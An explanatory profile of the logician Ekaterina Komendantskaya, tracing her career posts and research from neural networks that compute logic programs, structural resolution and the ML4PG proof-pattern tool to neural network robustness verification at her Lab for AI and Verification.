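# Ekaterina Komendantskaya: from logic programming to neural network verification

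## Posts, training and the ideas behind the work

Ekaterina Komendantskaya is a logician and computer scientist whose research connects mathematical logic with neural networks, the learned programs behind most of today's artificial intelligence. She is a professor in the School of Mathematical and Computer Sciences at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh and in the School of Electronics and Computer Science at the University of Southampton. She also leads the Lab for AI and Verification (LAIV), which she founded at Heriot-Watt in 2019. Early in her career she built neural networks that carry out logical deduction. She now uses logic to prove that neural networks, and the machines they control, behave safely.

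In *Ekaterina Komendantskaya*, her profile on the robotics site Robohub, Komendantskaya describes logic to lay readers as the study of the mathematical properties of thinking and reasoning, whether in political argument or scientific proof. She considers programming languages and software verification its most useful modern applications. She adds that the popularity of AI "demands giving safety and security guarantees" to a technology that affects everyday life.

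### Training and posts

Her list of publications on Heriot-Watt University's *Research Papers* page includes two conference papers from before her doctorate. The first, from 2003, concerns three-valued logics in the tradition of the American logician Stephen Kleene, which add a third value, roughly "undetermined", to true and false. She presented the second, on many-valued functions, in Moscow in 2004 at the Lomonosov conference for students and young scientists. She returned to Kleene's logics in a Russian-language article of 2009.

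Komendantskaya wrote her 2007 doctoral thesis in mathematics, *Learning and Deduction in Neural Networks and Logic*, at University College Cork in Ireland. Anthony Karel Seda supervised it, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry on her, and he co-authored five of her papers from 2005 to 2007. Her collaboration with John Power, then at the University of Edinburgh, also has its roots in those years. She lists among her early grants a project on category theory and models of computation that Seda and Power led together, and she and Power wrote papers together from 2008 to 2018.

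| Dates | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2007 | University College Cork, Department of Mathematics | PhD student |
| 13 months, including most of 2008 | INRIA Sophia-Antipolis, France | Postdoctoral researcher with Yves Bertot |
| From October 2008 | University of St Andrews | Research fellow |
| From between October 2009 and summer 2010, to early 2016 | University of Dundee | Research fellow and Lecturer; Senior Lecturer by August 2015; then Reader |
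| From 2016, probably March | Heriot-Watt University | Associate Professor by February 2017; Professor by June 2024 |
| From June 2024 or earlier | University of Southampton | Professor |

At INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, she was a member of the Marelle team, which worked on the theorem prover Coq (now Rocq). Her project was on automatic proofs about algorithms, including those whose output never ends.

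The fellowship that brought her to Scotland was funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder. According to the University of St Andrews' record for *Computational Logic in Artificial Neural Networks*, it ran from 1 October 2008 to 30 September 2011, with Roy Dyckhoff as principal investigator. She did not stay at St Andrews for all of it. According to her grant list, she was there in October 2009 and hosted Power at Dundee in July and August 2010. Her title page for the project, *CLANN in Dundee*, also gives Dundee's School of Computing as its address. The lectureship may therefore have begun after she arrived in Scotland.

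The Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' page *Prof. Ekaterina Komendantskaya* lists her as Lecturer and Reader at Dundee, without dates. Komendantskaya (2015) signed an advertisement for doctoral students, *2 PhD studentships in Computer Science at the University of Dundee*, as "Senior Lecturer, Head of PhD Studies". A readership ranks above a senior lectureship in Britain, so she most likely became Reader in her last months at Dundee.

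Komendantskaya appears to have moved from Dundee to Heriot-Watt University around the start of March 2016. The record for *Coalgebraic Logic Programming for Type Inference* held by UKRI, which now oversees EPSRC, shows the Dundee award ending on 29 February 2016 and a transferred award of £65,323 starting the next day. Grants of this kind usually move with the researcher who leads them. Power's report on his half of the project, also held by UKRI, describes her as "now moved to Heriot-Watt". The booklet for the *Workshop on Coalgebra, Horn Clause Logic Programming and Types*, which closed the grant at the end of November 2016, also lists her under Heriot-Watt.

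Her promotion to professor is harder to date, but it came between about 2019 and mid-2024. She was an associate professor in February 2017, when she advertised for a student in *Fully funded PhD position in CS at Heriot-Watt University, Edinburgh, Scotland* (Komendantskaya, 2017). The Edinburgh Centre for Robotics text gives the same rank, although it already mentions LAIV and her chairing of a 2020 conference. The University of Southampton's *Professor Ekaterina Komendantskaya* profile, online by June 2024, lists her as professor at both universities. Her Southampton post is in addition to the one at Heriot-Watt, which she still lists first on her homepage.

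### Logic programs and unification

A logic program consists of facts and if-then rules. The programmer does not spell out the steps of a calculation. Instead the user puts a question to the program, a query, and the computer searches for a proof of it. Here is a complete logic program about railway journeys, with variables in capital letters:

```
link(edinburgh, dundee).
link(dundee, aberdeen).
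reach(X, Y)  if  link(X, Y).
reach(X, Z)  if  link(X, Y) and reach(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines are facts. The third means that one can get from X to Y if there is a direct link, and the fourth that one can get from X to Z by taking a link to some Y and travelling on from there. Given the query `reach(edinburgh, aberdeen)`, the computer tries the third line first and looks for a direct link from Edinburgh to Aberdeen. It finds none, so it backs up and tries the fourth line, which requires a Y with a link from Edinburgh. The first fact supplies Dundee. The computer must then prove `reach(dundee, aberdeen)`, which follows from the third line and the second fact. Together, these steps prove that the journey is possible. Given the query `reach(edinburgh, W)`, the same four lines produce a list of destinations, because the computer searches for every value of W that has a proof.

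At each step the computer had to match a query against a fact or the head of a rule. It did this by unification, which looks for a substitution, a choice of values for the variables, that makes two logical expressions identical. For example, suppose the expressions are `pair(X, next(X))` and `pair(0, Y)`, where `next` means "the number after". Both begin with `pair`, so the computer compares their parts in order. The first parts match if X is 0. This changes `next(X)` in the second part to `next(0)`, so Y must be `next(0)`. Both expressions are then `pair(0, next(0))`.

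Unification can fail in two ways. The first is that the expressions start with different symbols, as `0` and `next(X)` do, so no value of `X` can make them equal. The second is that a variable would have to contain itself. No finite value of `X` can make `X` equal to `next(X)`, because `next(X)` always has one more `next` than `X`. Most textbook versions of the algorithm reject this case.

The procedure has uses well outside logic programming. Compilers use it to infer types, which means working out what kind of data each part of a program handles. The grant she took with her from Dundee was meant to improve the logic programming tools for type inference.

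### Neural networks, testing and proof

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers. Its behaviour depends on a set of adjustable constants, the weights, and a training procedure chooses these from examples. The smallest network has a single artificial neuron. Let it take two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and output 1 if

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* > 0

and 0 otherwise. With *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1 and *b* = −0.5, the neuron computes the logical "or" of inputs that are 0 or 1, since a single 1 lifts the sum above zero.

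Suppose the trainer wants "and" instead. On the input (1, 0) the neuron outputs 1, but the right answer is 0. When an output is too high, a classic training rule subtracts a fixed amount, say 0.5, from *b* and from the weight of every input that was 1. So *w*₁ falls to 0.5 and *b* to −1, while *w*₂ stays at 1. The sums for (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are now −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Only the last exceeds zero, so the neuron has learned "and" from one correction. But nobody could tell from the numbers 0.5, 1 and −1 that it computes "and" without doing the sums. The rule is just as hard to see in the weights of practical networks, which chain together thousands or billions of such units, usually with a smoother response than this all-or-nothing switch.

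The neuron has passed four tests. Suppose it now receives readings from two sensors, which can take any value between 0 and 1, and an engineer wants an output of 1 only if both readings exceed one half. This requirement is a specification, a precise statement of a property that the system must satisfy. The neuron violates it, although the results of all four tests are consistent with it. On the input (0.2, 1), the sum is 0.1 + 1 − 1 = 0.1, so the neuron outputs 1 even though the first reading is below one half.

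More tests might have exposed this fault, but they could not have ruled out others, because there are infinitely many pairs of readings. Formal verification replaces the tests with a mathematical proof that covers every allowed input. A different specification for the same neuron might require an output of 0 whenever neither reading exceeds 0.6. Both weights are positive, so the sum is greatest when both readings are 0.6, where it equals 0.3 + 0.6 − 1 = −0.1. Since even the greatest sum is negative, the output is 0 for every allowed pair.

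In a larger network some weights are negative and the sums pass through many layers, so checking one extreme case is no longer enough. A neural network verifier, an automated tool such as Marabou, instead searches for a proof or a counterexample. Either result covers only the property stated in the specification, so the proof about 0.6, though sound, does not help an engineer who cared about one half.

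### Interactive theorem provers

Some statements lie beyond the reach of a fully automatic tool, and for these logicians use an interactive theorem prover, software in which a person builds a proof and the machine checks it. Rocq, Agda and Isabelle are the best-known examples. A standard first exercise in Rocq is to prove that *n* + 0 = *n* for every natural number *n*. This looks too obvious to need a proof, but Rocq knows addition only through two defining equations, both of which work on the left-hand number:

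- 0 + *m* = *m*
- next(*n*) + *m* = next(*n* + *m*)

Neither equation has a zero to the right of the plus sign, so the user proposes a proof by induction, which Rocq splits into two smaller goals. One is 0 + 0 = 0, an instance of the first equation. The other is next(*n*) + 0 = next(*n*), to be proved under the assumption that *n* + 0 = *n*. By the second equation, the left side equals next(*n* + 0), which equals next(*n*) by the assumption. Rocq accepts the theorem only when both goals are proved.

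The division of labour matters for safety because a mistaken step does not get through, even if the human who supplies the idea is careless or wrong. But finding the strategy takes a person effort, and proofs about real software can run to many thousands of lines. A program that could learn from old proofs and suggest how to begin a new one is therefore appealing.

### Joining logic and learning

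Logic programs and neural networks have opposite strengths. Unification is exact, so changing one symbol can turn a match into a failure, however close the terms remain. Training a network usually means adjusting each weight in the direction that slightly reduces the error, which only works if the error changes gradually. A logical formula that is simply true or false provides no slope for this method to follow.

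Theorists had long known that neural networks could in principle carry out logical computation. The *CLANN agenda*, the programme of her fellowship, recounts that simple networks can compute the logical connectives, and that networks whose weights are fractions can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. These results establish that a network could run any logical procedure, but they give little indication of whether using one would be sensible or what learning would contribute. The agenda treats neural networks as an abstract model of computation and sets aside any resemblance to the brain. Its question is "how neural networks can cope with logical theories and calculi".

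Komendantskaya's later research interests include "AI for Verification", the use of statistical learning in theorem proving, and "Verification for AI", the attempt to prove learning systems correct and secure. Both areas, like her doctoral work on neural networks, concern how to combine exact logical reasoning with learned numerical functions.

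## Neural networks that compute logic, and machine learning for proofs, 2005 to 2018

When Komendantskaya began her doctorate in 2005, researchers already had a standard way to run a logic program on a neural network, which Steffen Hölldobler and Yvonne Kalinke had introduced in 1994. The computer in the railway example worked back from a query to the facts, whereas these networks start from the facts and compute everything that follows from them.

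### Networks that pass truth values

Komendantskaya illustrates the method in *Neurons or Symbols* (2009), a position paper from St Andrews, with a program of three lines:

```
A.
B.
C  if  A and B.
```

The network's input and output layers both have one neuron for each of the statements A, B and C. A hidden layer between them has one neuron for each line of the program. These are all-or-nothing neurons, which fire when their signals add up to more than a threshold. The hidden neurons for the two facts receive no signals and have a threshold of −0.5, so they always fire. The hidden neuron for the rule receives signals from A and B and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both do.

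Every input starts at 0. On the first pass, the two fact neurons switch on A and B in the output layer, while the rule neuron receives nothing and stays off. The network then copies its output back to the input layer. On the second pass, the rule neuron receives 1 + 1 = 2, which exceeds 1.5, so it switches on C. Further passes change nothing, so the program's true statements are A, B and C.

At Cork, Komendantskaya extended this construction to many-valued logic programs, whose statements can have values other than true and false. Much of her work there with Seda used bilattices, which are sets of truth values ordered both by how true they are and by how much information they carry. A claim then gets one value if a database has no evidence about it and another if the evidence is contradictory. In the corresponding networks, which she described with Seda and M. Lane in 2007, each neuron stood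 for a statement and one of its possible values, and extra layers handled the more complicated rules for combining values.

By 2009 she thought that this whole line of work had a common flaw, and she counted her own networks among the examples. The signals in such a network are truth values. The expressions themselves never enter it, so the network needs a separate neuron for every variable-free instance of every statement. Komendantskaya draws three consequences. The first concerns programs with infinitely many instances, such as this definition of the natural numbers:

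```
nat(0).
nat(next(X))  if  nat(X).
```

The network would need a neuron for `nat(0)`, another for `nat(next(0))`, and so on without end. It also cannot reason with variables, since no neuron stands for a query like `reach(edinburgh, W)`. It computes which statements are true, but does not start from a query and search for a proof.

Other researchers had tried to approximate the infinite networks with families of finite ones, and some had replaced the all-or-nothing neurons with smoother ones that could learn from data. Komendantskaya accepted that several of these systems worked well on practical problems, but complained that logicians had learned nothing from them about how a network might carry out inference, and that they had "not yet become a useful tool in computational logic".

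### Unification as error correction

Her alternative, which goes back to her thesis, was to put the expressions into the network and unify them by learning. For example, to unify P(x) with P(a), where x is a variable and a is a constant, each symbol gets a number, say 1 for P, 2 and 3 for the brackets, 5 for x and 9 for a. The network has four neurons, one for each symbol in the expression, and their weights are the code of P(x), which is (1, 2, 5, 3). Each neuron multiplies its weight by an input of 1 and subtracts the matching number in the code of P(a), which is (1, 2, 9, 3). The target for every neuron is 0.

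The output is (0, 0, −4, 0), so the third neuron misses its target by 4. Error-correction learning, the kind of rule used to train a neuron to compute "and" in the previous section, adds the error to the weight and turns 5 into 9. The weights are now (1, 2, 9, 3), the code of P(a), and the output is zero, so a single weight update has substituted a for x.

Without further checks, though, this rule would make any two expressions equal. If another constant b has the code 7, the rule also turns P(b) into P(a), although the two do not unify. Komendantskaya concedes that a general-purpose network is impossible without "a certain symbolic description" in the learning rule. The rule must check that it replaces x by a and never a by x, and that no variable comes to contain itself. If x has to become something longer, such as f(y), the network has to grow.

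She had already built such checks into a two-neuron network in *Unification by Error-Correction* (2008), written at INRIA. The network's signals are whole expressions, and she replaces the arithmetic of the learning rule with two operations. The first neuron finds the leftmost place where two expressions differ and returns the substitution that would make them match there, or a failure signal if no substitution would. This replaces subtracting the output from the target. The neuron then applies the substitution to both expressions, which replaces adding a correction to the weight. The second neuron keeps the list of substitutions. Given Q(f(x₁, x₂)) and Q(f(a₁, a₂)), the network first replaces x₁ with a₁, then x₂ with a₂, then finds no difference and stops. Laurent Théry wrote the two operations in Rocq.

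In the paper, she asks "Does the network really learn?" and answers that it follows the usual scheme of repeatedly comparing an output with a target and changing a weight to bring them closer. It does follow that scheme, but the two expressions being unified are themselves the starting weight and the target, so nothing the network learns from one pair helps it with the next. The replacement operations also contain most of the unification algorithm, including the check for whether a variable occurs inside the expression that would replace it. A sceptic could fairly call the result a symbolic algorithm in the form of a neural network.

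Komendantskaya defended such hybrids on practical grounds. Two neurons now did what had previously required a neuron for every instance. The same network could serve several purposes by switching between ordinary and symbolic learning rules. She also hoped for speed, since many such networks can run in parallel. Running them in parallel helps more with many separate pairs of expressions than with one large pair, because computer scientists believe unification is hard to divide among processors.

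*Parallel Rewriting in Neural Networks* (2009) covers a second example, in which parallelism comes more naturally. Six neurons with weights (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3) can apply the rewriting rule "replace every number by three times itself" through Hebbian learning, which increases each weight in proportion to the product of the neuron's input and output. With an input of 1, the output equals the weight, so at a learning rate of 2 each weight grows by twice its own value. One step changes all six weights at once, to (3, 6, 9, 3, 6, 9). Rewriting logical terms instead of numbers again requires symbolic additions to the learning rule.

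Her fellowship, which she began at St Andrews and continued at Dundee, was meant to build on these results. The CLANN project's agenda was to develop a neural network interpreter for logic programs and determine whether such an interpreter could improve existing methods of automated reasoning. In 2010 she wrote two papers with Krysia Broda and Artur d'Avila Garcez, whose networks were among those she had criticised the year before. One paper was about using types to ensure that neuro-symbolic computations are correct. In 2011 she published *Unification neural networks*, a fuller account of the unification networks, with a library of learning functions for MATLAB.

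By then her interests were changing. *Conference, Workshop, and Seminar Presentations*, Heriot-Watt University's list of her talks, includes "a personal perspective" on logic in neural networks, which she gave in Aberdeen, Kazakhstan and Stirling in February and March 2011. Every later talk on the list is about either infinite computations in logic programming or machine learning applied to proofs. When she returned to neural networks some years later, she used logic to constrain them from outside.

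### Logic programs that run forever

Computations that never end had occupied her since INRIA. She and Yves Bertot wrote two papers there on functions in Rocq that produce infinite data, such as an endless list. Rocq accepts a definition of this kind only if it can see that the function will keep delivering output. Computer scientists call this property productivity, and logic programming had no test for it. Two rules show why one is needed:

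```
zeros(cons(0, Y))  if  zeros(Y).
p(X)  if  p(X).
```

Here `cons(0, Y)` means a list that begins with 0 and continues as Y. Given the query `zeros(W)`, the computer sets W to `cons(0, Y)` and must then prove `zeros(Y)`, which supplies another 0. This repeats forever, but after a hundred steps the computer has found the first hundred items of the answer. The query `p(X)` also runs forever, but after a hundred steps it has found nothing about X. Ordinary resolution, the standard proof search of logic programming, returns no answer in either case.

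Komendantskaya and John Power approached the problem through category theory, a branch of mathematics. They treated a logic program without variables as a function that maps each statement to the sets of conditions that would prove it. In the three-line program above, C maps to {{A, B}}, because the only rule that proves it has two conditions, A and B. A maps to {∅}, because one line proves it with no conditions. A statement that no line could prove would map to ∅. Mathematicians call such a function a coalgebra. Applying it repeatedly produces a tree of all possible proofs, which the theory allows to be infinite.

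Komendantskaya, Power and Schmidt (2013) explain in *Coalgebraic Logic Programming* that variables complicated this picture. With variables, the theory no longer produced the trees that logic programmers knew, and they based a new dialect, CoALP, on the difference. CoALP has the syntax of ordinary logic programs but a different proof search. They also designed it for parallel execution, where ordinary resolution can go wrong because two processors working on different branches may choose different values for the same variable and so "prove" something false.

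Johann, Komendantskaya and Komendantskiy (2015), in *Structural Resolution for Logic Programming*, gave the method its later name and form. They split ordinary resolution into two kinds of step, matching and unification. Matching may fill in only the rule's variables, while unification may also fill in the query's. The computer unifies only when it can no longer match.

For `zeros(W)`, matching stops immediately because no choice of Y makes `cons(0, Y)` identical to the variable W. The computer then unifies, which turns the query into `zeros(cons(0, Y₁))`. Now the rule matches and leaves `zeros(Y₁)`, where matching stops again. Another unification turns the query into `zeros(cons(0, cons(0, Y₂)))`, which allows two matching steps before the next halt. Each round of matching uses up the structure that unification supplied, and each unification adds one more 0 to the answer. For `p(X)`, the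 rule matches the query and leaves `p(X)`, which it matches again. The computer never reaches unification, so it never adds anything to the answer. The test for productivity is therefore whether matching always halts.

An earlier method, coinductive logic programming, looks for loops instead. If a goal comes round again in a form that unifies with an earlier one, it stops and reports success. A third rule, which lists the numbers upwards from X, brings out the difference:

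| Rule | Loop detection | Matching alone | Produces an infinite answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `zeros(cons(0, Y)) if zeros(Y)` | Reports success | Halts | Yes |
| `from(X, cons(X, Y)) if from(next(X), Y)` | Never halts | Halts | Yes |
| `p(X) if p(X)` | Reports success | Never halts | No |

Loop detection misses the second rule because its goals contain 0, then 1, then 2, and so never repeat. It accepts the third rule, although Johann and colleagues regard that computation as meaningless.

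No algorithm can decide for every program whether matching halts. Komendantskaya, Johann and Schmidt (2016), in *A Productivity Checker for Logic Programming*, therefore developed a one-sided test, the first of its kind for logic programs. If a program passes, all its matching halts and at least one infinite computation exists, but some programs with both properties do not pass. The checker looks for an argument that shrinks as matching proceeds. In the `from` rule, the first argument grows from X to `next(X)`, so the usual termination tests fail, but the second shrinks from `cons(X, Y)` to Y, and one shrinking argument is enough. Because rules can also call one another, the checker has to build the trees of matching steps instead of checking each rule separately.

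Structural resolution can run forever on a query that ordinary resolution answers in a few steps, such as `reach(edinburgh, aberdeen)` in the railway program. The program's fourth line reduces this goal to `link(edinburgh, Y)` and `reach(Y, aberdeen)`. Matching may not set Y to Dundee, because that would change the goal. But the fourth line also matches `reach(Y, aberdeen)`, and then the goal after that, without end. Fu and Komendantskaya found the same behaviour in a similar program about connections in *A Type-Theoretic Approach to Resolution* (2015). They also found that the two methods can disagree even when matching halts. If one rule proves P(x) from Q(x) and a separate fact states P(c), matching commits to the rule and can miss the fact. The methods are equivalent if matching always halts and no two rules have conclusions that unify. Fu and Komendantskaya developed this result further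 in *Operational Semantics of Resolution and Productivity in Horn Clause Logic* (2016).

The intended application was type inference. UKRI records a £280,590 award to Dundee for this work from August 2013. According to the record, the methods could automate some difficult cases of type inference in the programming language Haskell, and the team discussed with Claudio Russo of Microsoft Research how to embed the algorithms in his software.

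### Finding patterns in proofs: ML4PG

Over the same years, Komendantskaya returned to machine learning with the more modest aim of using statistics to help a person write a proof, rather than making a network carry one out. *Machine Learning in Proof General* (Komendantskaya, Heras and Grov, 2012) describes the first version of ML4PG ("machine learning for Proof General"), an extension to a text-editor interface for theorem provers. A user who is stuck on a proof in Rocq can ask ML4PG for similar proofs from existing libraries.

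ML4PG describes a proof by the user's commands and their effects on the goal. For each of five consecutive steps, the first version recorded six features, including the command's name, the type of data it worked on, the goal's main symbol and the number of new goals produced. This makes a table of 30 entries. For example, the tables agree in 18 entries for two proofs, one that *n* × 0 = 0 and one that adding an empty list to the end of a list changes nothing. These proofs concern different kinds of data, but both use induction followed by simplification.

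The tool then turns each table into a row of numbers and passes the rows to a clustering algorithm, which groups similar items without needing labelled proofs. Because such algorithms start from random choices, ML4PG runs the algorithm 200 times and displays only the groups that recur often enough. The user sets how fine the grouping is, on a scale from 1 to 5. One weakness is that ML4PG assigns codes to commands and lemmas in the order they appear, so two commands with neighbouring codes may have nothing in common.

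Even so, the hints could be useful. In one example, the user wants to prove that twice the sum of the numbers up to *n* equals *n*(*n* + 1). At its finest setting, ML4PG picks only one lemma from a library of 205, the lemma that the product of the numbers from 1 to *n* is *n*!. The tables for the two proofs agree in 27 of 30 entries, and the old proof shows which library lemma to apply before using the induction hypothesis. The theorem that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² looks closer to the user's, but its table matches in only 11 entries.

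In *Recycling Proof Patterns in Coq*, Heras and Komendantskaya (2013) tested a later version of ML4PG, with eight features per proof step, in three case studies. The first used the 1,404 theorems in the basic library of SSReflect, a dialect of Rocq. ML4PG sorted them into 280 clusters, of which 154 contained theorems from different files. One cluster included both the theorem that addition is associative and the theorem that list concatenation is associative. In 83% of the clusters, the similarity was easy to see from the statements and proofs. Some of the other clusters grouped proofs that fitted nowhere else.

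For the second study they chose two libraries that both prove that Nash equilibria exist, situations in a game where no player gains by changing strategy alone. Among the 145 theorems, ML4PG found common patterns only in minor results, such as those about lists, although a user might expect to reuse proofs from one library in the other. The main proofs take different approaches. One works backwards from the end of the game, and the other relies on players' preferences containing no cycles. The comparison took the tool a few seconds, and without it a user would have had to read both libraries.

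The third study imitated a team verifying Java bytecode, the low-level instructions into which Java programs are translated. A new member has to prove that a program computes the factorial *n*!. The program keeps a running product *a*, which starts at 1. The new member gets stuck because induction on the case *a* = 1 fails, since *a* is no longer 1 after one round of the loop. ML4PG suggested earlier proofs about multiplication, powers and exponentiation, which all start with a more general lemma that covers every starting value. For the factorial, the lemma is that the loop returns *a* × *n*!, and setting *a* to 1 finishes the proof.

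The result depended on the settings. Using the common K-means algorithm at an intermediate setting, ML4PG isolated exactly the four related lemmas among 147. At the coarsest setting the clusters had 21 to 30 members, and at the finest none of the three algorithms found the pattern. Heras and Komendantskaya simulated the team and the novice themselves. They measured success by the user's experience and set no target for speed or for the number of theorems proved. The case studies are therefore evidence that the tool can find useful patterns, but they do not show how much time it would save a working team.

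Other researchers were then using machine learning to choose lemmas for fully automatic provers. Their methods described each theorem by up to a million features and needed large libraries to learn from. ML4PG used only a few dozen features and could work with a small library in the middle of a proof. Because it only displays the names of lemmas, a bad suggestion wastes the user's time but does no other harm. Komendantskaya and Heras later adapted the approach to ACL2, a prover used for verifying hardware and software, and returned to Rocq in a 2017 paper on mining proofs.

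## The Lab for AI and Verification and the turn to neural network safety

Komendantskaya's ML4PG used machine learning to help people write proofs. She founded the Lab for AI and Verification (LAIV) to also work on the converse problem of proving things about systems that learn. According to the slides of her talk *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning* (Komendantskaya, Kienitz and Kokke, 2020), the lab opened in March 2019, partly in response to demand from Edinburgh's robotics centres. Its first purpose, according to its own page, was to bring roboticists together with logicians and programming language specialists.

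Funding followed within months. These are the dates and partners in Komendantskaya's grant list:

| Dates | Project | Funder | Held with |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 to March 2020 | SecCon-NN, on "security contracts" for neural networks | National Cyber Security Centre | David Aspinall |
| April 2020 to March 2021 | CONVENER, on continuous verification | VETSS, a British research institute for trustworthy software | David Aspinall |
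| September 2020 to May 2025 | AISEC: AI Secure and Explainable by Construction | EPSRC | Aspinall, Robert Atkey, Verena Rieser and Burkhard Schafer |
| April 2021 to April 2022 | Neural Network Verification: in search of the missing spec | VETSS | Guy Katz |

AISEC was the largest of these. Imperial College London's page on CONVENER lists AISEC as an £800,000 grant. The project covered logic, law and language, with partners from each field. According to AISEC's team page, Aspinall, at Edinburgh, worked on software security and interfaces for theorem provers, while Atkey, at Strathclyde, designed type systems. Rieser led Heriot-Watt's research on chatbots and voice assistants. Schafer, a professor of computational legal theory at Edinburgh, had advised several governments.

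Among the younger members, Wen Kokke, a programming language researcher, wrote software for verifying neural networks. Matthew Daggitt had proved guarantees about network routing for his Cambridge doctorate and ran the standard library of the theorem prover Agda. Marco Casadio had studied training with logical constraints for his master's degree and stayed for a doctorate on verifying language systems. Katz, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, brought expertise in the verifiers. He was lead author on the papers that introduced Reluplex, an early algorithm for verifying neural networks, and its successor, Marabou.

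### Why examples cannot teach robustness

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make an accurate network misclassify it. The property that such a network lacks is robustness. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, a paper that Komendantskaya co-wrote, define it as follows. A network *f* is robust around an input *x̂* if, for every input *x*,

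‖*x̂* − *x*‖ ≤ ε implies ‖*f*(*x̂*) − *f*(*x*)‖ ≤ δ.

The bars measure distance. The number ε limits how far the input may move, and δ limits how far the output may move in response. The inputs within ε of *x̂* form a region called the ε-ball.

In her 2020 talk, Komendantskaya gave the example of a neuron that computes "and". It returns 1 if 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ − 0.9 is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. If each input may differ from 1 by up to 0.1, the smallest possible sum is 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.9 = 0, so the neuron returns 1 for all such inputs and is robust around (1, 1).

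If −0.9 is changed to −0.99, the neuron still gives the right answer for all four combinations of 0 and 1, but on the input (0.95, 0.95) its sum is −0.04 and it returns 0. If the training data consist of those four combinations, both neurons fit them equally well. Larger networks have the same problem. The definition of robustness covers every point in the ε-ball, and almost none of those points are in the data set, so someone has to state the property separately.

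### Robustness as a type

A function's type specifies the kind of data it accepts and returns, and a refinement type adds a condition, such as "a real number greater than 0". Kokke, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2020), in *Neural networks, secure by construction*, used refinement types to state what a network must do. For the neuron above, the type is:

```
(x1 : R{0.9 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.1}) → (x2 : R{0.9 ≤ x2 ≤ 1.1}) → (y : R{y = 1})
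```

In words, the function takes two real numbers between 0.9 and 1.1 and returns 1. The user trains the network in Python and exports it to F\*, a programming language with refinement types. The type checker translates the claim into a formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. Here the solver looks for two inputs in the permitted range that produce an output other than 1. If it proves there are none, the program passes the type check.

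Kokke and colleagues built two libraries on this principle, StarChild for F\* and Lazuli for Liquid Haskell. Users can write the network and its specification in one language without learning how solvers work. But the experiments showed that general-purpose SMT solvers cannot handle networks of useful size.

In *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning*, the paper that accompanied the talk, Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz (2020) use a small network for recognising handwritten digits to illustrate the problem. Such a network might have 784 inputs, one for each pixel, followed by 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. That makes 784 × 128 + 128 + 128 × 10 + 10 = 101,770 weights, and every input occurs at least 1,280 times in the solver's formula. Many networks also use exponentials, which most solvers do not support. The one suitable solver they knew of, MetiTarski, was unlikely to find a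 proof with more than four or five variables.

### Continuous verification

They dealt with these obstacles by changing the network. Someone verifying ordinary software usually has to take the program as it is, but many different sets of weights let a neural network do its job about equally well, and the engineer rarely cares which. If a proof fails or takes too long, the engineer can shrink the network, replace its curved functions with straight-line pieces, or retrain it with the desired property as part of the training goal. The verifier then checks the new network.

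In the example, the solver would reject the neuron with −0.99 and might return (0.9, 0.9) as a counterexample. Retraining could raise the constant to −0.9, and the new neuron would pass. Komendantskaya and colleagues called this cycle continuous verification. The name refers to the continuous mathematics that lets training adjust a network gradually, but the cycle may also go on indefinitely, since each retraining on new data requires a new proof. They wanted programmers to state only the network's basic design and the required property, and software to run the cycle.

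Retraining may never produce a network that is both accurate and provably robust. The method also depends on training for the right property, and researchers were using the word "robustness" for several properties.

### Four meanings of robustness

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, which they presented at a leading verification conference in 2022, worked out which property each common training method aims at:

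| Property | Requirement for every *x* within ε of *x̂* | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | *x* gets the correct label | Data augmentation |
| Standard robustness | The output moves by at most δ | Adversarial training |
| Lipschitz robustness | The output moves by at most *L* times as far as the input | Lipschitz training |
| Strong classification robustness | The correct label scores above a threshold, such as 0.52 | Training with logical constraints |

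Data augmentation adds slightly altered copies of the training images. Adversarial training searches the ε-ball for the alteration that causes the largest error and trains the network on it. Lipschitz training limits how sharply the network can respond to any change. The fourth method converts a logical formula into a penalty that training tries to reduce. It cannot handle classification robustness directly, because the highest-scoring label changes abruptly. Strong classification robustness avoids this problem because it depends only on the correct label's score. The method also works with standard and Lipschitz robustness.

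Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness for a suitable δ, and strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the threshold is above one half. Neither definition in one pair implies either definition in the other. Suppose a network gives a blurred digit a 51% chance of being a 7. If a tiny change to the image lowers this to 49%, the label may flip to 9, which violates classification robustness even though the output has barely changed. If the change raises the figure to 91%, the label stays the same, so this violates standard robustness but not classification robustness.

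For the experiments, Casadio and colleagues used Fashion MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and a set of German traffic signs, each with ten classes. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 30 neurons, small enough for Marabou, and had Marabou check 200 test images from each set with ε = 0.1. The table gives the percentage of images around which each network had the property:

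| Images | Property checked | Ordinary training | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Classification | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Clothing | Standard | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Traffic signs | Classification | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Traffic signs | Standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |

With ordinary training, almost no image passed. Random testing would have done little to reveal this. In similar but larger networks, with 100 hidden neurons, random samples from the ε-balls satisfied standard robustness every time and strong classification robustness more than 98% of the time. Training these larger networks for Lipschitz robustness changed accuracy only slightly, from 88.2% to 86.6% on clothing and from 92.4% to 93.1% on traffic signs.

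No network was Lipschitz robust around even one image. Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend training for the stronger Lipschitz property and verifying the weaker standard one. The table supports this advice, but their choice of parameters may explain part of the effect. In training, they set both *L* and δ to 10, so with ε = 0.1 the Lipschitz property allowed the output to change by at most 1, while the standard property allowed a change of up to 10. A fairer comparison of the two definitions would have used δ = 1.

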